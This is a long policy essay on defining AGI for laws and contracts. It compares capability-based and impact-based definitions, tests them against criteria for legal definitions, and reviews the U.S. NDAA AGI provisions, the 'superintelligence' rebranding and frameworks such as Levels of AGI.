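# Defining AGI for governance: by capability or by impact

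## What AGI means and what a definition in a rule has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, but there is no agreed exact definition. For most of its history the term labelled a research goal, and its looseness did little harm. It now appears in government strategies and commercial contracts, and people drafting laws and treaties on advanced AI have to decide whether to use it too. A loose term causes trouble in such documents because duties, rights or large sums of money may depend on whether a particular system counts as AGI.

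A drafter can mark the point where special rules begin by capability or by impact. A capability-based definition depends on what a system can do, usually as shown by tests, while an impact-based definition depends on how AI affects, or could affect, the economy, power or people.

### The term and its rival meanings

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take over from people at nearly every stage of industry or war that needs human thought. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks ranging from organising a mine to planning a battle.

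The AI field got the name from a different source. Around 2002 the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and disliked their working title, "Real AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that they asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors disliked the existing phrase "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude about systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. They wanted a contrast with narrow AI, meaning programs built for a single task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the new term as an attempt to return to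 the field's original goal after years of work on games and other single tasks.

The meaning of AGI then narrowed. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and Mitchell notes that common definitions stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A system that could do none of the physical work in a mine might meet a current definition but not Gubrud's.

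Current definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, uses the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert, even on projects that last months.

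These definitions differ in whether they compare AI with humans in general, one well-educated adult, or experts. They also differ in the tasks they cover. Economically valuable work includes much manual labour, and Baum and Villasenor (2023) pointed out in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* that the most common American jobs include cashier, janitor and bartender. Hendrycks and colleagues consider only cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone would pay for them. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people, while the other two require it only to match them.

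### Capability, potential impact and realised impact

Definitions of other terms for advanced AI vary too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms. Some describe a system's form, while others describe the technical route to it, its effects on society, or the particular abilities that would make it dangerous.

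Impact-based definitions need dividing further, because the impact can be realised or potential. A realised impact has already happened and can be observed. A potential impact is one that a system is judged able to cause but has not caused. Maas's entries for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, include both. One describes AI that "precipitates a transition" on that scale, so nothing qualifies until the transition is under way. Another covers any AI technology "with potential to lead to practically irreversible change", which could include a model that has never been released. A third describes software that causes a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, but it assumes in brackets that everyone uses the software wherever it would pay, which makes the impact potential rather than realised.

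Critics who say that impact-based definitions come too late usually mean definitions based on realised impact, and they are right about those. The criticism does not apply to definitions based on potential impact, but these have a different weakness, because somebody has to predict what a system would do if people used it widely. Much of the evidence for that prediction will come from the same capability tests that a capability-based definition relies on. The prediction also needs assumptions about the world outside the model. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as potential only, with consequences that depend on the organisations, markets and institutions that adopt the technology.

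A rule that depends on realised impact might not apply until long after the capability exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three moments: a capability first exists, probably inside one company; products and workflows then absorb it; and later still it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old gaps may not hold. Forecasters still expect a gap. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts are now dated,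 and part of the 69-year difference comes from the wording of the questions. But on those estimates, a rule triggered by full automation would take effect about two generations later than one triggered by the capability.

### Why jagged capabilities matter

A system has jagged capabilities when it far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others they find easy. The image comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found a "jagged technological frontier" where AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how users experience this. A model can answer one prompt correctly and give a confident, wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, and its average accuracy does little to help users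 predict which they will get.

The pattern also appears across whole areas of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten cognitive domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 reached 27 per cent of the AGI mark. GPT-5, in 2025, reached 57 per cent, with critical deficits in long-term memory storage but much stronger results in other areas. Newer models will have different profiles. This matters to a drafter because a model's total score can rise while its abilities remain very uneven.

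The choice between definitions matters mainly because AI improves unevenly, so systems start to pass exams, hold down jobs and learn new skills at different times. Sarma and colleagues give two ways this can happen: a system might do most economically valuable work while lacking the ability to set and pursue its own goals, and a system well short of AGI on any definition might still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

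*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies five families of definition to the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be decided under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A sixth position is that the term is too empty for a yes or no answer. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to argument. Even so, better evidence about AI systems seems unlikely to settle the disagreement, because the families measure different things.

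### What a definition does in a rule

Maas distinguishes three purposes for defining AI: building it, studying its effects on society, and regulating it. For the first two, researchers can use several definitions at once and drop any that stop being useful. They can also treat AGI as a matter of degree. Baum and Villasenor compare it to animal intelligence, which biologists place on a spectrum with many dimensions instead of sorting species into intelligent and unintelligent.

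Whoever applies a rule must eventually decide, yes or no, whether it covers a given system. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett explains in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) that a regulation's scope determines what it regulates, whom it binds, and where and when it applies. The drafter uses a term to say what the regulation applies to, and defines that term elsewhere. The regulation therefore covers only the systems that fit the definition. The definition often serves as a trigger, the condition that brings a legal or contractual duty into force, and it can also set the limits of a public agency's enforcement power. If the drafter leaves the term undefined, courts in many jurisdictions will give it its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind.

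The choice of definition affects policy before any court interprets it. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

### Tests for a good legal definition

Schuett lists six requirements for legal definitions. A definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases the rule should not cover, or under-inclusive, missing cases it should cover. It must be precise enough that people can tell whether a particular case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort, using information they would normally have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

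Most of these requirements have roots in higher law. European Union law forbids measures that go further than their objectives require, which rules out over-inclusive definitions, and its principle of legal certainty entitles people to know exactly what their obligations are. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Practicability and flexibility are matters of good legislative practice. Schuett considered only the EU and the United States and expected the list to be incomplete. The list also concerns legislation. Constitutional courts will not strike down a private contract because its trigger is vague, though the parties may dispute its meaning for years.

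Schuett responds to the objection that laws are full of imprecise words and courts still manage to apply them. Schuett argues that some terms are vaguer than others, and that leaving a very vague one to judges only means that they have to define it instead. Their definition would have to meet the same requirements.

A definition used in rules on advanced AI has to pass two more tests. The first is whether it applies in time. Maas records a similar proposal, called "ex ante clarity", under which one should be able to tell before a model's release, and ideally before its development, whether it meets the definition. Maas also warns that terms based on societal impact may be applicable only in retrospect, once models have spread through the economy. A definition flexible enough to keep up with every technical change can still fail this test by taking effect a decade late.

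Second, the definition has to be hard to game. The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and its drafters banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly, putting them in orbit. With AI, the motives for gaming a definition are commercial as well as military. Developers know their own models better than any regulator does, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many of the proposed definitions come from the companies that sell the systems.

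Two ordinary traffic rules show how the eight tests pull against one another.

| Test | Speed limit of 100 km/h | Ban on dangerous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Weak: catches a careful driver doing 110 on an empty, dry road | Strong: leaves that driver alone |
| Not under-inclusive | Weak: misses a driver doing 90 in thick fog | Strong: covers fog, ice and a driver who is half asleep |
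| Precise | Strong: one number | Weak: two sensible judges can disagree about a borderline case |
| Understandable | Strong: the number is on a sign | Fair: every driver has some idea of danger, but not the same idea |
| Practicable | Strong: a camera is enough | Weak: needs witnesses and a hearing |
| Flexible | Fair: better brakes may call for a new number | Strong: covers new distractions, such as phones, without amendment |
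| Applies in time | Strong: drivers can check the speedometer before they break the rule | Fair: needs no crash, though many cases begin with one |
| Hard to game | Fair: drivers brake for the camera and speed up after it | Fair: there is no number to stay just under, but plenty to dispute in court |

Neither a speed limit nor a ban on dangerous driving passes every test, and many countries keep both. A speed limit uses speed as an easily measured proxy for danger, which is the law's real concern. The ban on dangerous driving addresses potential harm directly but is less precise. A third kind of rule, the offence of causing death by driving, depends on realised harm. It leaves little doubt about whether the harm occurred, but it applies too late to help the person who died. Traffic law can accept that delay because the harm from one crash is limited and the penalty may deter other drivers.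 Where the feared harm is large and irreversible, a rule that applies only after the harm occurs offers very little protection.

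## Deciding whether the rule needs the term AGI at all

Before defining AGI, a drafter should check whether the rule needs the term, since a law can regulate advanced AI without it. The answer depends on the purpose of the provision where the term would appear, because a term that is harmless in a preamble can make a penalty clause unworkable.

### Four uses, and how much vagueness each tolerates

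Governments and companies use the term AGI in documents mainly to set an agenda, commission a study, frame a forecast or trigger a legal duty.

An agenda can be very vague about what AGI means. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the company's mission to "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". Readers with quite different ideas of AGI can all understand that sentence, and nobody has to act on it by a certain date. The same is true of a treaty preamble or a minister's speech.

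A study needs somewhat more precision because the people doing it have to know what to look at, but they can choose a definition themselves or work with several. If the mandate is loose, the likely harm is a report that misses what its sponsors wanted, or two yearly reports that measure different things.

Forecasts need fixed criteria so that people can compare and score them. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus have to publish the conditions for resolving each question. Sarma and colleagues point out that this narrows the target and probably makes the forecast dates earlier. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to roughly 2033 in early 2026, under criteria less demanding than many common definitions. Even under a single definition, rewording the question can shift experts' estimates by ten to fifteen years. A forecast of "AGI by 2033" is therefore of little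 use to a planner who doesn't know the criteria.

A term that triggers a duty or the loss of a right needs the most precise definition, because the party affected has every reason to argue about its meaning, as the parties to a contract like Microsoft's with OpenAI might. Three companies that are trying to build AGI seem to have noticed this in their own safety policies. Sarma and colleagues observe that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind call for extra precautions when a model shows specific dangerous capabilities, with no threshold for general intelligence.

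### The case for dropping the term

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the argument most useful to someone drafting a rule in a 2026 essay. She begins by arguing that AI's capabilities are uneven, so a system is unlikely to meet most of the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system would have done so, and the differences between the definitions would hardly have mattered.

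Toner argues that recognising AGI when we see it, which many people hoped would avoid the problem, has already failed. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas with no single point at the centre. Fuzzy concepts such as love and justice are still useful as long as the listener can tell roughly which direction the speaker means. AGI worked well in this way in the early 2000s, when AI filtered spam or read postcodes and every version of AGI lay far off in the same direction. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term no longer indicates a direction. One listener may picture a 2025 reasoning model with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third a machine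 that works exactly like a human brain. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT turned out to be general in a way earlier systems were not, though it was far from human level at most things.

The essay then separates two things people want to say when they reach for the word. Some want to predict a phase change, a point after which the world works differently. Toner's advice to them is to name the milestone and give the reason it matters, and the essay offers four:

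- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-reinforcing progress;
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses;
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips and could therefore dispense with them;
- AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status, which should change how people treat it.

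Those who only want to say that AI still has a long way to improve can say just that, or use "superintelligence". Toner also cites a warning from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" bore readers and mean very different things to different people. For people who expect radical change, the essay recommends using vivid events as markers, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Economic statistics are poorer markers, in this view, because they might not reflect even a huge transformation.

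This is a strong case against using AGI as a trigger or as the subject of a forecast, because both require people to agree on when AGI has arrived. It is a weaker case against using the term in an agenda, and Toner concedes that vagueness sometimes helps, as in "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful soon.

The suggested replacements are also not ready to be used as legal text. A company could keep one employee approving experiments and deny that its research was "fully" automated. "As adaptable as humans" brings back the comparison with people that made AGI hard to define, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Self-sufficiency is a clearer condition, but a rule that waited until AI could run its own power stations would come too late to enforce. Naming the milestone still helps a drafter because each one, unlike the term "AGI" on its own, comes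 with a reason that indicates what the rule should do. For example, a drafter worried about runaway research might provide for laboratory inspections, while one worried about lasting unemployment might change taxes and benefits.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the idea of a phase change. They say no capability threshold will produce sudden effects, because firms and institutions take a long time to adopt a technology and reorganise around it. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, where a test explosion was unmistakable proof of a capability with immediate consequences. They argue that an announcement of AGI would not prove such a capability, and would not help businesses plan or governments decide how to respond.

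Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about the economy. A law that changed unemployment insurance on the day a laboratory declared AGI would act on the wrong date, probably by years. Some harms, however, need very little adoption. A model that could help design a pathogen matters as soon as one malicious person can use it. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose that safety and security measures respond to what systems can do, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rules out AGI as a single trigger for all policy, but it still allows triggers based on capabilities that are dangerous in a few hands, and it is no objection to studying AGI. A committee could usefully study the questions they raise about adoption.

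Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal for research. Their paper, *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, describes six traps:

- an illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides disagreement about aims;
- worse science, because nobody can test progress towards an ill-defined goal;
- a presumption that the goal is value-neutral;
- a "goal lottery", in which incentives and luck select the field's aims;
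- a "generality debt", in which the promise of a general system lets people postpone hard design decisions;
- the exclusion of people and kinds of expertise that ought to shape the goal.

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks count as intelligent or valuable and whose performance sets the standard, and those are political and ethical choices even when they look technical.

*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a Tech Policy Press article by one of the paper's co-authors, cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77 per cent of the experts preferred prioritising AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The question was about what researchers should build, so the answers don't show whether a legislature should prepare for what companies are building anyway.

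A law can use a value-laden term, as legal definitions of poverty, disability and adulthood already do. It is better for a legislature to choose those values than for a company to do so in its charter, so the argument that AGI is value-laden mainly counts against copying a developer's definition into a statute. The illusion of consensus is a more serious problem for treaty drafters, because two governments can sign the same sentence about AGI but disagree about what each has promised.

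The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds a commercial reason for suspicion, arguing that the promise of a technology that will transform society is central to how AI companies attract investors. A drafter therefore has reason to distrust the companies' dates and definitions. But the sales motive isn't evidence about whether the systems will work, since people also exaggerate when they sell real products.

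Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech goes furthest, calling AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to Tess Malone's account of the research for Georgia Tech, one reason for calm is that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own. The recommended alternative to a single AI law is focused rules for particular fields, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers dealing with AI and copyright.

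This argument is only partly about words. It is also about what is possible. If no system could ever be AGI, a law triggered by AGI would never apply, and the legislature would have wasted its time. The point about the physical world is weaker than it seems, because a system that people direct, or that has access to a computer network, can do damage without a body. The charge that AGI distracts from narrower rules is easier to check. In its commentary on the American defence authorisation act for 2026, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists an AGI provision among the notable ones, along with a framework for assessing AI models, security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. In that act, at least, interest in AGI did not prevent Congress from passing narrower rules. One act is weak evidence, but supporting Mueller's charge would require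 cases in which interest in AGI did displace other rules.

The proposal for field-by-field rules also has a gap. The same model can answer a patient's question and look for weaknesses in a bank's software. A medical regulator and a banking regulator could each approve the use in its own field while nobody examined the model as a whole, or how well its developer guards it against theft.

### The case for keeping it

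The best reason to have a term for generality is that some risks exist because one system can do many things, including things its developer never planned, so a list of regulated applications will always miss the next one. It is less clear that the term has to be AGI. The European Union already regulates "general-purpose AI", which covers models able to do many different tasks and requires no comparison with human ability. Toner remarks drily that this is "obviously a totally different thing" from artificial general intelligence. The difference is real, and useful to a drafter, because one can establish that a model does many kinds of task without deciding whether it does them as well as a person. A rule needs AGI's added claim about the level of ability only if the problem begins near human level, for instance when an organisation could hand a whole department, or a chain of command, over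 to software.

A second argument is that institutions have to prepare before anyone knows the details. Sarma and colleagues accept that the definitions conflict but still think governments should plan for AGI, just as defence ministries plan for a war over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 without agreeing on how likely either is. When their report appeared in early 2026, some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. A government that waited for an agreed definition could easily wait longer than that.

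When the same report turns from planning to action, it stops using the term AGI. It recommends concrete triggers for revisiting plans, such as AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own, or the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. These are close to the milestones Toner asks for. The defenders of planning for AGI and the leading critic of the term therefore give similar advice about triggers and differ mainly over what to call the plan.

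An expert panel led by the futurist Jerome Glenn wrote *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) for the council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel's members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They called for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI and proposed a global observatory, a certification system for safe and trustworthy AGI, a framework convention and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. These proposals differ greatly in how precise a definition of AGI they need. A special session could debate AGI without defining it. An observatory would have to choose indicators, but it could revise them each year. Certification would need a more settled definition, because inspectors have to know which systems need a certificate and companies have to know before they build one. The panel's case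 for urgency supports the session and the observatory well, but it cannot supply that definition.

In legal scholarship, Doker's *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (2025) calls AGI a technological ambition unlike any before it and approaches it through the theory of wicked problems, which planners developed for social problems that have no definitive formulation. If AGI fits that description, we should expect arguments about its meaning to continue, and preparation should not wait for them to end. But the theory also implies that nobody will later discover the correct definition, so a legislature should not leave the term undefined in a clause that imposes penalties.

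One argument for using the term AGI is that the public already knows it. Legislators can explain an AGI committee to voters more easily than a committee on, say, systems with advanced autonomous research capabilities, and advocacy groups find it easier to rally support. But people disagree about what the word means, sometimes within the same company. Toner quotes Google DeepMind describing AGI as AI that is as capable as people at "most" cognitive tasks, and the company's head, Demis Hassabis, describing it as a system that can exhibit "all" the cognitive capabilities humans can. Familiarity can also make a legal problem worse, since a judge who looked for the ordinary meaning of AGI would find several.

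### What Congress did with the word

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025) in the U.S. Senate, a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. The bill defined AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks in defined domains.

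This definition would have been a poor trigger. "Potential" could cover an unfinished model that might meet the standard after more training, and the bill did not specify which people set the standard, what counts as a cognitive task or how many tasks make "most". These gaps did not matter because the definition only set out what a committee would consider, and the committee's authority would have expired at the end of 2027.

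Congress enacted a revised version in December 2025 as part of the yearly defence authorisation act. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) calls the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and omits the earlier definition of AGI. It defines only "artificial intelligence", by reference to an earlier act, and "innovation ecosystem". Four of the committee's six duties still mention AGI. The committee must make policy for systems more advanced than any existing ones, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI, forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and plan defences against its use.

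Congress used different words for the other two duties. The Senate bill had called for an analysis of the military applications of AGI and a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt it. The enacted text instead covers putting "advanced or general purpose" AI into military networks, and adopting it with human decision-making and the ability to override the system. Congress thus kept the term AGI for duties that involve looking ahead or watching rivals, but used a broader term for decisions about systems that officials may install. This division makes sense, whether or not anyone planned it, because an officer deciding how to supervise a new system should not be able to postpone the question by saying that the system is not AGI.

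Because the act does not define AGI, DefenseScoop's news report on the compromise bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), explained the term with a description from IBM. In that description, AI matches or exceeds human abilities "across any task", a far higher bar than the "most cognitive tasks" of the Senate bill. The committee could comply with the act using either definition, but it might report that AGI was remote under IBM's and close under the Senate's. The act partly makes up for this by requiring a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public, so readers will at least be able to see which meaning the committee chose.

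The advocacy group ARI welcomed the section in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* because, it argued, preparing for future AI risks "requires planning and leadership today". That reason is enough for a committee with a deadline and no power over private companies, but it would not justify using the same undefined term in a licence condition.

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan offered an amendment to the next year's defence bill that tried again to define AGI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" and define AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". The listed domains include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, persuasion, model autonomy, research and self-improvement. The list improves on "most cognitive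 tasks" because it shows which capabilities are of concern. But a reader cannot tell whether a system must match experts in every listed domain or only in many of them. It is also unclear what expert human performance at "model autonomy" would be.

The U.S. House of Representatives amendment would also require the Pentagon to keep its own definitions of several tiers of AGI for use in intelligence work and procurement, apparently because its author expected a single threshold to be too crude. For the most operational task, preventing the spread of dangerous systems, it tells officials to define the "critical capabilities" that would pose a grave threat if an adversary stole them. Once again, the text switches from AGI to particular capabilities where someone would have to secure something.

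### Whether "superintelligence" avoids the problem

People have increasingly been using "superintelligence" instead of AGI. In OpenAI's five principles of April 2026, Altman uses AGI only twice, in the mission statement and in a reference to "other AGI efforts". He uses "superintelligence" once, in a warning that a handful of companies might control it and hold power over everyone else. The document defines neither term. A statement of aims hardly needs definitions, but without them a regulator could not take a threshold from it.

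Toner recommends "superintelligence" with a reservation. The term is also vague, and it helps only because today's AI is still well short of anything it might mean, as was once true of AGI. That gap makes the term usable in discussion for a few years, but a statute may have to last for decades. If AI keeps improving, it will become unclear whether systems count as superintelligence, as has already happened with AGI.

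The ordinary definitions of superintelligence give no reason to expect that it would be easier to tell when a system qualifies as superintelligent than when it qualifies as AGI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in most or all cognitive tasks, and "most or all" leaves room for the same disagreement as definitions of AGI. An AI company founder interviewed in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) described intelligence that surpasses the best human minds "across virtually every field". A system with jagged capabilities could surpass everyone alive in nearly all fields and still fail at a few that matter. Requiring AI to be "far more capable" removes the borderline cases near human level, but it creates new ones higher up, where people may struggle to judge the system's work at all.

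American policy has since given "superintelligence" another meaning. In September 2026 President Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial", told the UN General Assembly that the United States would call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the executive order that followed on 29 September, which requires the executive branch to use "SI" in place of "AI" as far as the law permits and not to "acknowledge" the older term. The new name therefore covers all AI, including narrow systems such as spam filters. The homeland security secretary replied "We call it 'SI' around here" in November when a reporter asked whether an AI fault might have grounded flights nationwide.

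In the US-China talks on AI, the White House uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's account of the September summit, in which the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", open a communication channel for "SI incidents" and refer to AI as SI. They had not set a threshold of any kind, so the new name does not show that diplomats had moved past AGI to a higher one. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the agreement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side, and they are nearly identical except that the US statement has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI".

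The mismatch does little harm in a dialogue, because both sides know what they are there to discuss, but it would matter more in a binding agreement. Suppose the two governments promised to notify each other of "SI incidents", and an ordinary trading program with no superhuman abilities caused a crash in both countries' markets. The promise would cover the crash under the White House's meaning but not under the usual meaning of superintelligence, so a government that preferred to keep quiet would have an argument for doing so. Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel. Using "AI" in both texts would not resolve that uncertainty.

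According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Trump's order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". The deadline passed on 28 November, and in early December Giella reported that the term's definition and officials' use of it were still causing confusion. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in the same month as the order, uses the word for something it would outlaw. An American drafter who writes "superintelligence" without defining it could now mean either the technology that bill would ban or any software the government uses.

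### Redrafting a clause without the term

A drafter can test a clause by replacing "AGI" with the concern behind the rule. If the clause becomes clearer, the term was not helping. The clauses below are invented examples, one for each use.

| Draft clause | What happens if readers disagree about AGI | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| "Recognising that AGI may bring great benefits and grave risks" (preamble) | Very little, as nobody has to do anything | Leave it |
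| "The committee shall report each year on progress towards AGI" | The committee may change its meaning between reports | Keep the term, but make the committee publish its definition and explain any change |
| "The agency shall forecast the arrival of AGI" | Nobody can compare the forecasts or score them | Ask for dates for named events, such as AI completing a multiweek software project unaided |
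| "A developer shall notify the regulator before releasing AGI" | The developer denies that its model is AGI, and the regulator cannot prove otherwise | Name the ability or effect that makes notice necessary, and say how to establish it |

The last redraft is much the hardest. The drafter of a notification duty might fear that criminals will use the model to attack hospitals, that it will put a million people out of work, or that its owner will gain too much power over a government. The term "AGI" lets people with any of these fears support the same bill, which helps the bill in committee. But each fear requires different evidence and a different deadline. Notice before release may help protect hospitals, while job losses will depend on what employers do over the following years. If the bill's supporters cannot agree on a replacement for the term, they have not agreed on what the duty is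 for, and defining AGI will only pass that disagreement on to the regulator.

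## Defining AGI by what a system can do

A clause triggered by AGI or by a specific ability needs a way to establish that a system has reached that threshold. Google DeepMind has proposed ranking a system's work against that of skilled adults. Hendrycks and colleagues give AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. Computer scientist François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns something new. These approaches measure different things, so a system can pass by one measure and fail by another.

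### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* compares the scheme to the industry standard for self-driving cars, in which a car moves up a level as it takes over more of the driving.

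A tester rates a system by comparing its work on one task with that of adults who have the relevant skill. A system at the 50th percentile is "Competent", and one below that is "Emerging". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the higher levels as "Expert" (90th percentile), "Virtuoso" (99th percentile) and "Superhuman" (better than every human). The tester then repeats the comparison on other tasks. AlphaGo is a Virtuoso, but a narrow one because it plays only the board game Go. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, which include learning new skills.

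Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level that Aguilera Briones considers closest to what people had usually meant by "AGI".

A drafter could attach heavier duties to each higher level, and a percentile is easy to explain to a legislator. The word "most" creates a problem, though. Suppose a system outperforms 99 per cent of skilled adults on 45 tasks out of a hundred, but only 40 per cent of them on the other 55. It would not count as Competent AGI, although it could replace leading specialists at nearly half the tasks. A much weaker system that reached the 51st percentile on 51 tasks and failed the rest would qualify. The result also depends on which hundred tasks the tester picks, and the framework has no fixed list.

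This makes the original rating hard to update. Current models would rank far above Competent in mathematics, but rating them across most tasks would require human results for each task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels, says that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of the abilities an AGI would have to match. A rule based on percentiles would also require someone to pay for the human testing and repeat it as people's skills changed.

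### The psychometric definition

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, replaces the open-ended range of tasks with a list of ten broad abilities. The paper starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results and that shaped most modern intelligence tests. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

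| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 scored seven of the ten points. It got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, which testers can measure with a card-sorting game whose rule the player has to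 infer from feedback.

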